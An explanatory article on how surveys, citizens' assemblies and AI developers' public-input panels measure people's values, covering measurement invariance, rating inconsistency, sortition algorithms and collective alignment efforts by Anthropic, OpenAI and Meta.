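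*Configural invariance* means that the same questions group together in every country. For example, people who score high on one purity question tend to score high on the others. Without it, researchers can't assume that "purity" is a single thing everywhere.

*Metric invariance* also requires equal slopes. Countries A and B meet this condition because in both, people with a concern of 4 score one point higher than people with a concern of 2. In country C the same difference in concern raises the score by only half a point, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that its people are more alike.

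*Scalar invariance* requires equal starting levels as well. It fails if people in country B score half a point higher than equally concerned people in country A, perhaps because agreeing is polite in country B. Comparing two countries' averages or pooling their answers into one global average requires scalar invariance.

The original MFQ does not reliably meet these conditions. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tested a short version in 30 societies. The five concerns appeared in both WEIRD and other societies, but the strength of the link between questions and concerns differed, which is a problem at the metric level. Atari and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 countries in which even the five-part structure may not have held. They also point out that raw scores from Iran and the United States are not comparable.

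Atari and colleagues therefore wrote a new version, the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality (equal shares for everyone) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit). The old questionnaire combined them, so two people could both score high on fairness while wanting opposite things. The team tested the new questions on 3,902 people in 19 populations, about 205 in each, and reports that they are reliable and valid across cultures.

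Alignment, one of their methods, estimates each population's average without requiring every slope and starting level to be identical. It selects the solution in which most questions work in nearly the same way across populations and a few differ a lot. This is more realistic than perfect equality. But if most questions shifted in the same direction in one country, the estimates could wrongly show a difference in values.

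Most moral-judgment panels ask only one question about each issue, so researchers can't run any of these tests. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say that a doctor may hide a diagnosis, researchers can't tell from that question alone whether the two countries differ in their values or in how people answer.

### Testing questions before asking them

Researchers can still look for misunderstandings in advance through *cognitive interviews*, in which people explain what they think a question means and how they reached an answer. According to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Gallup used them to prepare questions for more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll. Local interviewers spoke to 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including some who did not use AI.

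Most people took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every kind of AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI as computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused more people than it helped. Gallup replaced it with common uses, such as writing text and making images, and named AI tools familiar in each country.

Gallup had also planned to ask whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, but many were both. One woman in India said that she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". The final version asks a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, so people can report both. This format also makes the results more sensitive to people who tend to say yes to every question.

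Another change is that respondents who have never heard of AI skip the questions about attitudes, which affects whom the results describe. If 60% of a country's adults have heard of AI and 50% of those are worried, the worried make up 30% of all adults. Reporting only the 50% figure narrows the target population to adults who have heard of AI.

The interviews were useful but few. If Gallup interviewed 12 people in each country, a misunderstanding that affects one person in ten had a 72% chance of appearing at least once in that country's interviews. The interviews could not reveal a misunderstanding that occurs only in the other 136 or more countries. Lau and Nugroho present the 2026 poll as the first real test of the questions and say Gallup will check whether the definition produces comparable answers.

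Even this much testing appears unusual. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed to have representative samples, though they used the term inconsistently. In 38, the researchers designed the survey without feedback from participants. Eleven papers had no author from the countries they studied, and only six had an author from the Global South.

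Someone who grew up with a language is more likely to notice that a word is insulting or that a scenario makes no sense. However, a local co-author does not guarantee a good question, and a foreign team can test its questions well. The median survey had 607 participants. Spending a small part of the budget on a dozen conversations in each country would often have improved the results more than adding a few respondents.

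Tahaei and colleagues cite two British health surveys as an example of what can go wrong. One estimated that 1% of Bangladeshi women in the United Kingdom smoked, and the other estimated 6%. The surveys' estimates for the European majority did not differ in this way.

### Answers without opinions

Someone can understand a question and still have no view on it. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when interviewers repeated a political question months later, many people gave answers almost unrelated to their first ones. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different preference.

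Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI developers often mistake both kinds of answer for human values when they train chatbots on people's ratings. They examined two sets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, both on scales of up to 100. In PRISM, one rater scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot would be, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

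The same person often gave quite different scores to two very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning, but even among the pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

To find out why, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings. The classification also relied heavily on the content of the exchange. For example, an unstable rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude because there was little to have an opinion about. The figures are therefore not independent evidence of what the raters were thinking.

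Inconsistency may also affect the verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent answers make a panel too permissive, but they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from the scale, since a rater who gives everything 100 is perfectly consistent and also very strict.

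Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so weighting the sample by them would not remove it. The inconsistency also does not always cancel out in a large sample. Suppose 80% of people with a settled view approve of an act in each of two countries, and everyone else answers at random. A survey will show 71% approval in the first country if 30% of people there have no settled view, and 62% in the second if 60% have none. The nine-point gap would look like a moral disagreement, even though people with settled views approve at the same rate in both countries.

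The easiest way to detect this is to ask some people the same question again a few weeks later. Half of those who answer at random will change their answer, which is 15% of respondents in the first country and 30% in the second. Doubling these figures gives the share of people without a view, as long as nobody with a view has changed their mind and nobody without one has repeated an answer they remembered.

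Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this test and three others: rewording a question without changing its meaning, changing the order of the options, and asking several questions about the same value. A large panel need not repeat every question, since repeating a small set would reveal most of the problem. None of the four tests detects people who consistently misunderstand a question. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will seem reliable. Only cognitive interviews or a test of measurement invariance would reveal the difference.

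It is less clear what to do with people who turn out to have no settled view. Deleting their answers makes the results more stable, but these people belong to the target population, and the rule will apply to them as much as to anyone else. A researcher can report them as undecided. She can also give them information, time and other people to talk to, then ask again.

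## Does drawing members by lot and letting them deliberate improve a panel?

Organisers who want people to learn about and discuss a question before judging it usually hold a *citizens' assembly*, in which a few dozen to a few hundred members vote on recommendations. Political scientists call any such group a *mini-public*. Organisers choose the members by *sortition*, or selection by lot, so nobody can campaign for a seat. Procaccia, in *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, compares an assembly to a legislature whose members have all agreed not to seek another term, which frees them to vote as they think right. Irish politicians, for example, had long avoided debating their constitution's ban on abortion until an assembly took up the question in 2016. Voters repealed the ban two years later.

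### Two lotteries

Sortition usually has two stages. The organisers first invite thousands of people at random, and typically 2% to 5% accept. A second lottery then fills the panel from these volunteers. Graduates and some other groups accept more often, so the organisers set quotas to make the panel resemble the population.

Suppose eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four, in a town where half the adults are graduates. A plain lottery would give each volunteer a 40% chance of selection, but a third of the possible panels would have no non-graduates, and only 13% would have two. A quota of two from each group would guarantee a balanced panel, but each graduate would have a 25% chance of selection, while both non-graduates would be certain to be chosen.

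These unequal chances can make up for unequal acceptance rates at the first stage. If the organisers invited 100 people from each group, 8% of the graduates and 2% of the non-graduates accepted. Over both stages, an invited graduate then had a chance of 8% × 25% = 2%, and an invited non-graduate had a chance of 2% × 100% = 2%. Among the people who were willing to serve, the chances were still unfair, at 25% for graduates and 100% for non-graduates.

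Like weights, quotas cannot make the two non-graduates who accepted resemble the 98 who did not. An assembly takes far more time than a survey, so its volunteers may be even less typical.

### Raising the lowest chance

Many different panels can usually meet the same set of quotas, and how the organiser chooses among them determines each volunteer's chance of being selected. Suppose eight people volunteer for a panel of two, which must include one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person under 40 and one person aged 40 or over. Only nine pairs meet both quotas: eight that combine a younger graduate with an older non-graduate, and one that combines the only older graduate with the only younger non-graduate.

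| Volunteers | Number | Chance each if all nine pairs are equally likely | Chance each under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger graduates | 4 | 22% | 20% |
| Older non-graduates | 2 | 44% | 40% |
| Older graduate | 1 | 11% | 20% |
| Younger non-graduate | 1 | 11% | 20% |

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents LEXIMIN, a method that raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. Here it picks the ninth pair 20% of the time instead of 11%. Picking that pair more often would push the younger graduates' chances below 20%.

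Real pools allow too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, and repeats this until no such panel exists. Finally, it draws one panel from the lottery.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, an older method that picks members one at a time, on data from ten real panels in Europe and North America. These are four of them:

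| Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

On nine of the ten panels, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. These volunteers tended to have several traits that were over-represented in the pool. Even if such people volunteer more often, that would not even out their chances over both stages, because LEGACY's lowest chance was typically less than a hundredth of the average. They would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as everyone else, which is impossible if 2% to 5% of people accept. Under LEXIMIN, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of the average.

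The lottery can also be held in public. For a panel in Michigan, the organisers converted LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number live. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that her chance of being chosen was 4.7%.

LEXIMIN has spread quickly. The Sortition Foundation had used it for more than 40 panels by June 2021. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used it to choose whose ratings would train a language model.

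### A random map, but not random people

Nobody has an address list for the whole world, so a global assembly needs another way to send invitations. The main test so far is the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which civil society groups held online from October to December 2021. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*.

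A computer first drew 100 points on a world map, favoring more populous areas but capping the number in the largest countries. The points fell in 49 countries and territories. China and India got 18 each and the United States got five. None fell in Haiti or the Pacific islands, although climate change threatens them severely.

The organisers then found a local organisation near each point to act as a "community host". Each host had to recruit four to six people within 200 kilometres, including some who did not think climate change was an emergency. A second lottery picked one person per point from this pool of 675 so that the whole group matched the world's population.

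The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and recruits, but some hosts recruited friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances. Many hosts had little time, and lockdowns kept them from knocking on doors. A host in Latin America said approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous. Hosts under authoritarian governments found it hard to invite random people to a political event.

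The locations were random, but many people's chances of selection depended partly on whom the host knew, which favoured those with links to civil society groups. Curato and colleagues also point out that in a close-knit community, a host may know everyone.

The final group still matched its targets closely. Half the members were women, 17% were 60 or over and 32% had left school before the age of 12 or never attended. Few online panels reach that many people with so little schooling.

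A hundred seats is also very few for the world's cultures. Without the cap, a people of eight million, about 0.1% of humanity, would have had less than a 10% chance of getting even one seat. Even if the 100 members were a perfectly random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points on a question that split them evenly.

Defenders of small assemblies can reply that members are there to exchange reasons as well as to be counted, and that one farmer who describes a failed harvest may change the views of 99 others. This can happen only if she is present and the others understand her.

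### Taking part through an interpreter

Every member received $600. This was a large sum for people who earn less than ten dollars a day, but members in places with poor infrastructure or a civil war spent some of it on equipment or a safe place to connect from. Hosts supplied interpreters, devices and internet access. Even so, one woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

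The members spoke at least 13 languages, but the sessions ran in English, and 64% of members needed an interpreter. The quality of the interpreting varied, and some interpreters had to condense a long story into one sentence. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that another member's interpreter was giving opinions that the other member had not expressed. Several people who did not speak English said they felt intimidated, and that English speakers seemed more confident and appeared to dominate the discussion.

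This undermines part of the case for drawing lots, because giving people the same chance of a seat does not give them an equal say. Curato and colleagues suggest training interpreters and letting some small groups work in a shared language, with interpretation only for observers and for conclusions that go to the full assembly. They also found that members were most engaged when expressing themselves through videos, music or dance instead of speeches.

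### Learning more than arguing

The members spent 68 hours in session over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six. They reported learning a great deal about climate change and feeling more confident talking about it. Many had experienced floods, fires or droughts, and some had not previously connected these with the assembly's subject.

Curato and colleagues found much less deliberation, which they define as weighing preferences, values and interests together. Members often treated the sessions as a class, with the facilitator as teacher and the experts as the source of correct answers. One facilitator recalled that people paraphrased the briefing when she wanted to know what they thought. Most expert talks were recordings, so members could rarely question the speakers.

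Politeness also suppressed disagreement. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to raise concerns about a Chinese-owned coal plant on the island where they lived, but stayed silent to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. The assembly recommended action against ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, without closely examining how this would work or whether it would be effective.

The evaluation draws on 48 interviews as well as surveys, transcripts and direct observation. The evaluators deliberately interviewed disadvantaged members, who probably had more trouble taking part than others did. The lead author chaired one of the project's advisory committees, and her research centre was a founding partner. These ties make the criticisms more credible, because the evaluators had reason to want the assembly to look good.

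### Whoever writes the briefing

According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, a committee of experts chose the assembly's question and developed its information booklet. The question was broad: how can humanity address the climate crisis "in a fair and effective way?" But the committee focused on what could happen within five years, which left little room for proposals to shrink the economy or replace capitalism. The experts also concentrated more on cutting emissions than on adapting to a hotter climate, which matters most to many poor countries.

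The members' discussions had much the same gaps. Curato and colleagues suggest that the briefing may partly explain this, though they call it a conjecture. Members could have reached the same views without the briefing, since many governments and UN bodies also prefer solutions within the existing economic system.

At recruitment, 32% of members said that climate change was not a global crisis, and another 8% did not know. Yet the evaluators found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. The briefing may have persuaded the doubters, or they may have kept quiet. Some may never have had a settled view, since many members told the evaluators that they had known too little about climate change to answer the recruitment question meaningfully. Whether this is a good or bad result for deliberation depends on whether the doubters changed their minds freely or were afraid to speak.

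In a foreword to the report by Curato and colleagues, the political theorist John Dryzek defends the assembly by comparing it with the alternatives. He calls the UN's consultations on its 2015 development goals haphazard and largely inconsequential, and notes that organisations from rich countries dominate global civil society. The assembly, in which a third of the members had little or no schooling, included people whom those channels miss. This is a good reason to hold more assemblies, but it does not show that this one reached the conclusions the world's people would have reached.

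### Did the discussion change anyone's mind?

A larger panel with a comparison group can better measure changes of opinion. Meta has organised Community Forums with Stanford University using *Deliberative Polling*. In this method, a sample of people answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again.

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what principles should guide AI chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). That is nearly 400 people per country, enough to estimate each country's percentages to within about five points if the sample is random. In October 2024, participants in another forum discussed how AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, should behave towards their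 users. Meta lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, or about 180 per country.

NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that 49.8% of 393 American participants in the 2023 forum thought beforehand that AI had a positive impact, and that more than half thought so afterwards. One or two people changing their minds could have turned that minority into a majority, so crossing 50% does not by itself show a substantial shift in opinion.

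People might also have changed their minds without the forum, for example because of something in the news. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) therefore surveyed a control group that did not deliberate. It compared the two groups' demographics and opinions at the start, then used a method called *difference in differences* to compare how their opinions changed. If support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group, the forum's estimated effect is 12 minus 5, or 7 percentage points. This estimate is right only if participants would have changed as much as the control group did without the forum.

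Even a well-matched control group cannot show whether the briefing or the discussion caused the change. An organiser could find out by giving a third group the briefing without any discussion. The distinction matters because reading a document costs far less than interpreters and weeks of meetings. It matters even more when the sponsor has an interest in the answer, as Meta does when people judge AI. A fourth group could get a briefing written by the company's critics. If its members reached the same conclusions, the organiser could more plausibly attribute those conclusions to the participants' own judgment.

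Discussion also makes answers less independent, because people in the same small group hear the same arguments. If differences between groups of ten account for a tenth of the variation in final answers, the design effect is 1.9, so the 393 Americans give only as much precision as about 207 people who hadn't discussed the question together.

### When members stop resembling the public

Successful deliberation can also make a panel's opinions less representative of the public's. Suppose 50% of both the panel and the public approve of a rule at first, and 70% of the panel approve after deliberating. The public, who have not read the briefing, still approve at 50%. A headline saying "70% of people approve" would be false, because the members now differ from everyone else in what they know and whom they have listened to.

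Supporters of deliberation say a panel is meant to show what people would think after considering the arguments, whereas a survey shows what they think now. That considered judgment may be more useful to someone writing a rule, but whether it may bind people who did not take part is a separate question.

Organisers can check whether a panel's verdict is stable by giving several panels the same task, although nobody can observe the considered opinion of the whole population. Two panels of 100 can easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance, and by more if discussion shifts opinion differently in each panel. Larger gaps would suggest that the result depends on who happened to speak, who moderated or what the briefing left out, which organisers could not detect from one panel, however well chosen.

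Publishing the members' opinions from before and after deliberation, along with a survey of the public, would also help. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on a 40-person assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, which made 20 proposals in November 2025, and on a survey of 734 residents. The assembly can develop proposals, which is hard to do in a questionnaire, but describing public opinion takes a survey of many more than 40 people.

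### New assemblies, and plans for one on AI

In January 2026, another Global Citizens' Assembly began work with 105 people from around the world. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) gives its question as "what changes, if any" people should make to how they grow, share and eat food. The words "if any" at least allow members to reject the premise that change is necessary. By March, the assembly had finished its transnational sessions, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

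For AI, global assemblies are still mostly proposals. A white paper of July 2026, which the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes, calls for a "citizens' track" alongside the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Davies (2024), in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out five options:

- an assembly that reviews AI summits and scientific reports
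- an independent global assembly on AI
- a series of separate dialogues around the world
- a large online process that uses technology to collect and combine views
- AI questions added to other deliberations

Separate dialogues would address some of the Global Assembly's main problems. An organiser could hold 50 meetings of 40 people, which would seat 2,000 members instead of 100. Each meeting could be in a local language, and different meetings could have different briefings. Local facilitators would also be more likely to notice a question that made no sense in their area. But a coal miner would no longer hear directly from someone whose island is flooding. Somebody would also have to combine 50 sets of conclusions, and that person could shape the result as much as the committee that wrote the 2021 briefing did.

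## What have AI developers' panels found, and what did they change?

AI developers have been asking online panels value-laden questions since 2023. Some panels wrote rules for a model or commented on a developer's existing rules. Others supplied preference data, meaning records of which AI answers people preferred.

### Americans write a constitution

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, ran an early panel with the Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write a *constitution*, a list of principles that a language model is trained to follow. A survey company recruited them to match the country on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which it did not track.

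The team also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much. But going by that figure, the filter could have excluded up to about two fifths of adults. The excluded adults may also be affected by chatbots, and may want different things from them.

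Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything.

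To combine the votes, Polis first sorted participants into groups who tended to vote alike, and found two. For each statement, the researchers then multiplied the share of one group who agreed by the share of the other. They call the result *group-aware consensus*. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
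|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.38 |
| Statement B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

Statement A has more supporters, but B gets the higher score because neither group opposes it.

The team wanted the public's constitution to contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, so it took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. A statement that everyone in one group supported would still fail if only 72% of the other group agreed.

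This rule protects a minority from principles it strongly dislikes, but only if the minority votes differently enough to form one of the two groups. A small religious community whose members were split between the two groups would hardly affect either percentage. The rule also removes most of the questions that divide people, so the constitution can't show how a model should handle them.

Anthropic's researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively instead of refusing to answer. The public's principles therefore seem to have changed the model's behavior, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed them.

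### PRISM and the choice of sample

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) draws on a more international panel of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers. The panel includes one sample matched to the US census and another matched to the UK census. Participants described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held conversations with language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored the answers. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

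PRISM links each score to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it instead of combining the scores into one verdict, so other researchers can decide whose scores to include and how to weight them. But participants mostly discussed different things, and only one person rated the answers to each prompt. If Kenyans gave lower scores than Americans, they might have different values, or they might have asked harder questions.

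The dataset's creators wanted to study how decisions about sampling affect people's welfare. A researcher can do this by letting a sample choose between two models and then checking how everyone would have rated the choice, including people outside the sample. For example, suppose a population consists of two equal groups:

| | Score from group 1 | Score from group 2 | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
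| Model A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |

A panel drawn only from group 1 would choose model A, and a balanced panel would choose B. Group 1 loses 20 points from the switch and group 2 gains 35.

As with the Moral Machine, the mix of people sampled matters less on questions where groups agree, but an organiser has to sample every group to find out which questions those are.

### Checking OpenAI's rules

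In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which the company was using to prepare for broader public input. OpenAI's 19-country panel followed in August.

Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. OpenAI had a model write answers that reflected different opinions and added one from GPT-4o, its standard chatbot model at the time. Participants ranked the answers and explained why, in their native language if they wished. They did not read or vote on the rules.

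To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its own models, rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. The 80% agreement is therefore between the panel and one model's interpretation of the rules, and another model might interpret them differently. OpenAI also notes that GPT-5 Thinking had learned from data about human preferences. It may have agreed with people partly because of that training, not only because of the rules.

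The figure is also less impressive if it counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's later work does, because random ranking would give 50% agreement. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in them, suggested changes to the Model Spec, and tested whether each change would bring the rankings closer to the panel's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and suggested changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as a case where participants would have wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

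OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. A summary on a news site, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), names three of the decisions:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience | Adopted | The existing wording was ambiguous |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | It could enable political targeting on a large scale |
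| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product development |

OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, which state an existing principle more clearly, from changes to the principles themselves. According to LLMBase, the adopted proposal was a clarification. Participants supported the two proposals that would have loosened a restriction, but neither passed.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the panel on political content. Someone who ranks four answers to one request can't see what would happen if millions of people made similar requests. Jaques raised much the same problem about judging a single crash instead of a policy. Participants who ranked erotic content were also not asked to weigh it against children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

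But OpenAI could have told the participants about those risks and asked them again. It also did not show them the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have thought the proposals reflected their views. The company says more deliberation is needed before it makes more consequential changes.

### CoVal's lists of criteria

Because a ranking shows which answer people prefer but not why, OpenAI's panel members also rated six criteria for each prompt, from −10 for something the answer should avoid to +10 for something it should do. They could add their own criteria, but nobody else rated those. Hitzig and colleagues published the results as CoVal in two versions.

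The full version has about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, and preserves disagreements. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion calls for avoiding moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for including relevant Islamic context.

The reduced version keeps at most four highly rated criteria per prompt. A language model merged similar criteria and removed conflicting ones, and people reviewed the results. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the dominant views on the panel.

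One prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the reduced criteria, the chatbot should keep a neutral tone and not express personal opinions, and should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. In many countries, a large part of the public would reject that affirmation. The reduced criteria don't show whether anyone on the panel rejected it too.

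### One person's criterion

To score an answer with the full version, CoVal adds up the contributions of all the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the highest possible total. Each criterion contributes:

average rating × fourth root of the number of raters

Suppose the prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, and the panel's ratings are these:

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution |
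|---|---|---|---|
| Cites evidence from real trials | +6 | 16 | +12 |
| Gives arguments on both sides | +4 | 16 | +8 |
| Takes a one-sided position | −5 | 16 | −10 |
| Explains where the idea came from | +10 | 1 | +10 |

The highest possible total is 12 + 8 + 10, or 30. An answer that cites evidence and gives both sides scores 20, or 67%. If it also explains where the idea came from, it scores 100%, even though only one person asked for that explanation.

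The fourth root of 16 is 2, so 16 people count for only twice as much as one person who gives the same rating. This helps people with unusual concerns, but also gives a lot of influence to anyone who writes an extra criterion and rates it +10. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that no single way of combining the ratings is correct, and they have published the raw data so others can try different formulas.

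The reduced version simply counts the share of its criteria that an answer meets.

### Do the criteria predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. The 982 participants included 685 people from the original panel and 297 new people from 31 countries. For each prompt, participants ranked the answer that the original panel had liked best and two revisions of it by a language model, one meant to meet more of the criteria and the other to be generally more helpful and clear.

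When two answers had different scores, individual participants in both the original and new groups preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking better, on about 75% of pairs for the full version and 76% for the reduced one.

The two figures differ because people disagree. If 60% of people preferred the first answer in every pair, a score that always favoured that answer would match the majority every time but individual choices only 60% of the time. A developer who optimised a model for that score would satisfy the majority on every prompt, even though 40% of people would prefer a different answer.

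The results from the new participants are encouraging because these people had no part in writing the criteria. But the test does not show that the criteria express the world's values. If hardly any participants share a community's view, the scores could still predict participants' choices well without reflecting that view.

Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to compare five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. All of them scored well above 50%. Versions that reason before answering did better than the ordinary chat versions, and an internal version that complied more often with harmful requests did worst. The researchers present CoVal mainly as a way to diagnose how models behave. They warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to write long answers that address every criterion only superficially.

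OpenAI still supports such panels. In March 2026, its *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company was investing in.

### Are people's preferences among the options?

In all these studies except the Polis exercise, participants ranked or scored answers from language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether such answers cover the range of what people want. Most of the team worked at Meta.

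The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. About a quarter of the world's people live in these five countries, and none of the countries is in Africa.

Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and chose the best of four answers to each. One was a default answer from Llama, Meta's language model. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most of the requests concerned two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified in the World Values Survey:

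- *Secular-rational* values emphasise reason and social change, while *traditional* values emphasise religion and inherited beliefs.
- *Self-expression* values emphasise individual autonomy, while *survival* values emphasise economic and physical security.

On the first contrast, for instance, a participant got 1 for choosing a secular answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one. Each person's score was their average over all relevant requests. In every country, most people scored near the middle, but substantial minorities leaned towards each of the four combinations of values.

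The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the answers. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

### What the 41% means

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. They counted a person as aligned if, on each of the two contrasts, the person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model. For example, if the lowest model scores were 0.55 for secular values and 0.60 for self-expression, someone with scores of 0.70 and 0.65 would count as aligned, but someone with 0.70 and 0.40 would not.

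The 41% figure is the share of people whose average values fall on the models' side of both cut-offs, not the share of the models' answers that people liked. It could exclude someone whose score is just below one cut-off.

Two features of the calculation may also make the gap look larger than it is. First, it leaves out every case where a participant chose the default Llama answer, and someone who often chose it may have been quite happy with what models already write. Second, each person's scores came from only about 14 requests, or about seven per contrast if the requests were evenly divided. If people chose among the three selected answers at random, their scores would average near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models answered all the requests, so their scores vary less by chance, and some of the extra variety among people is probably noise.

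### A value nobody offers

The sets of answers themselves are better evidence for the researchers' argument. Developers usually generate the options for a panel by asking a model the same thing several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that on average only 15% of sets of four answers included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values.

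In one of their examples, a grieving user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that mentions the support of the user's faith, and others would prefer one that says healing takes time. If all four options are secular, a religious participant still has to choose one, and the developer will record that choice as a preference for a secular answer.

Suppose 40% of people would choose a traditional answer whenever one is offered. If only 15% of the sets of answers include one, people will choose it at most 6% of the time, and a model trained on the data will predict that hardly anyone wants such answers. Adding participants or weighting them differently would not help much, as with the Moral Machine's missing option for equal treatment.

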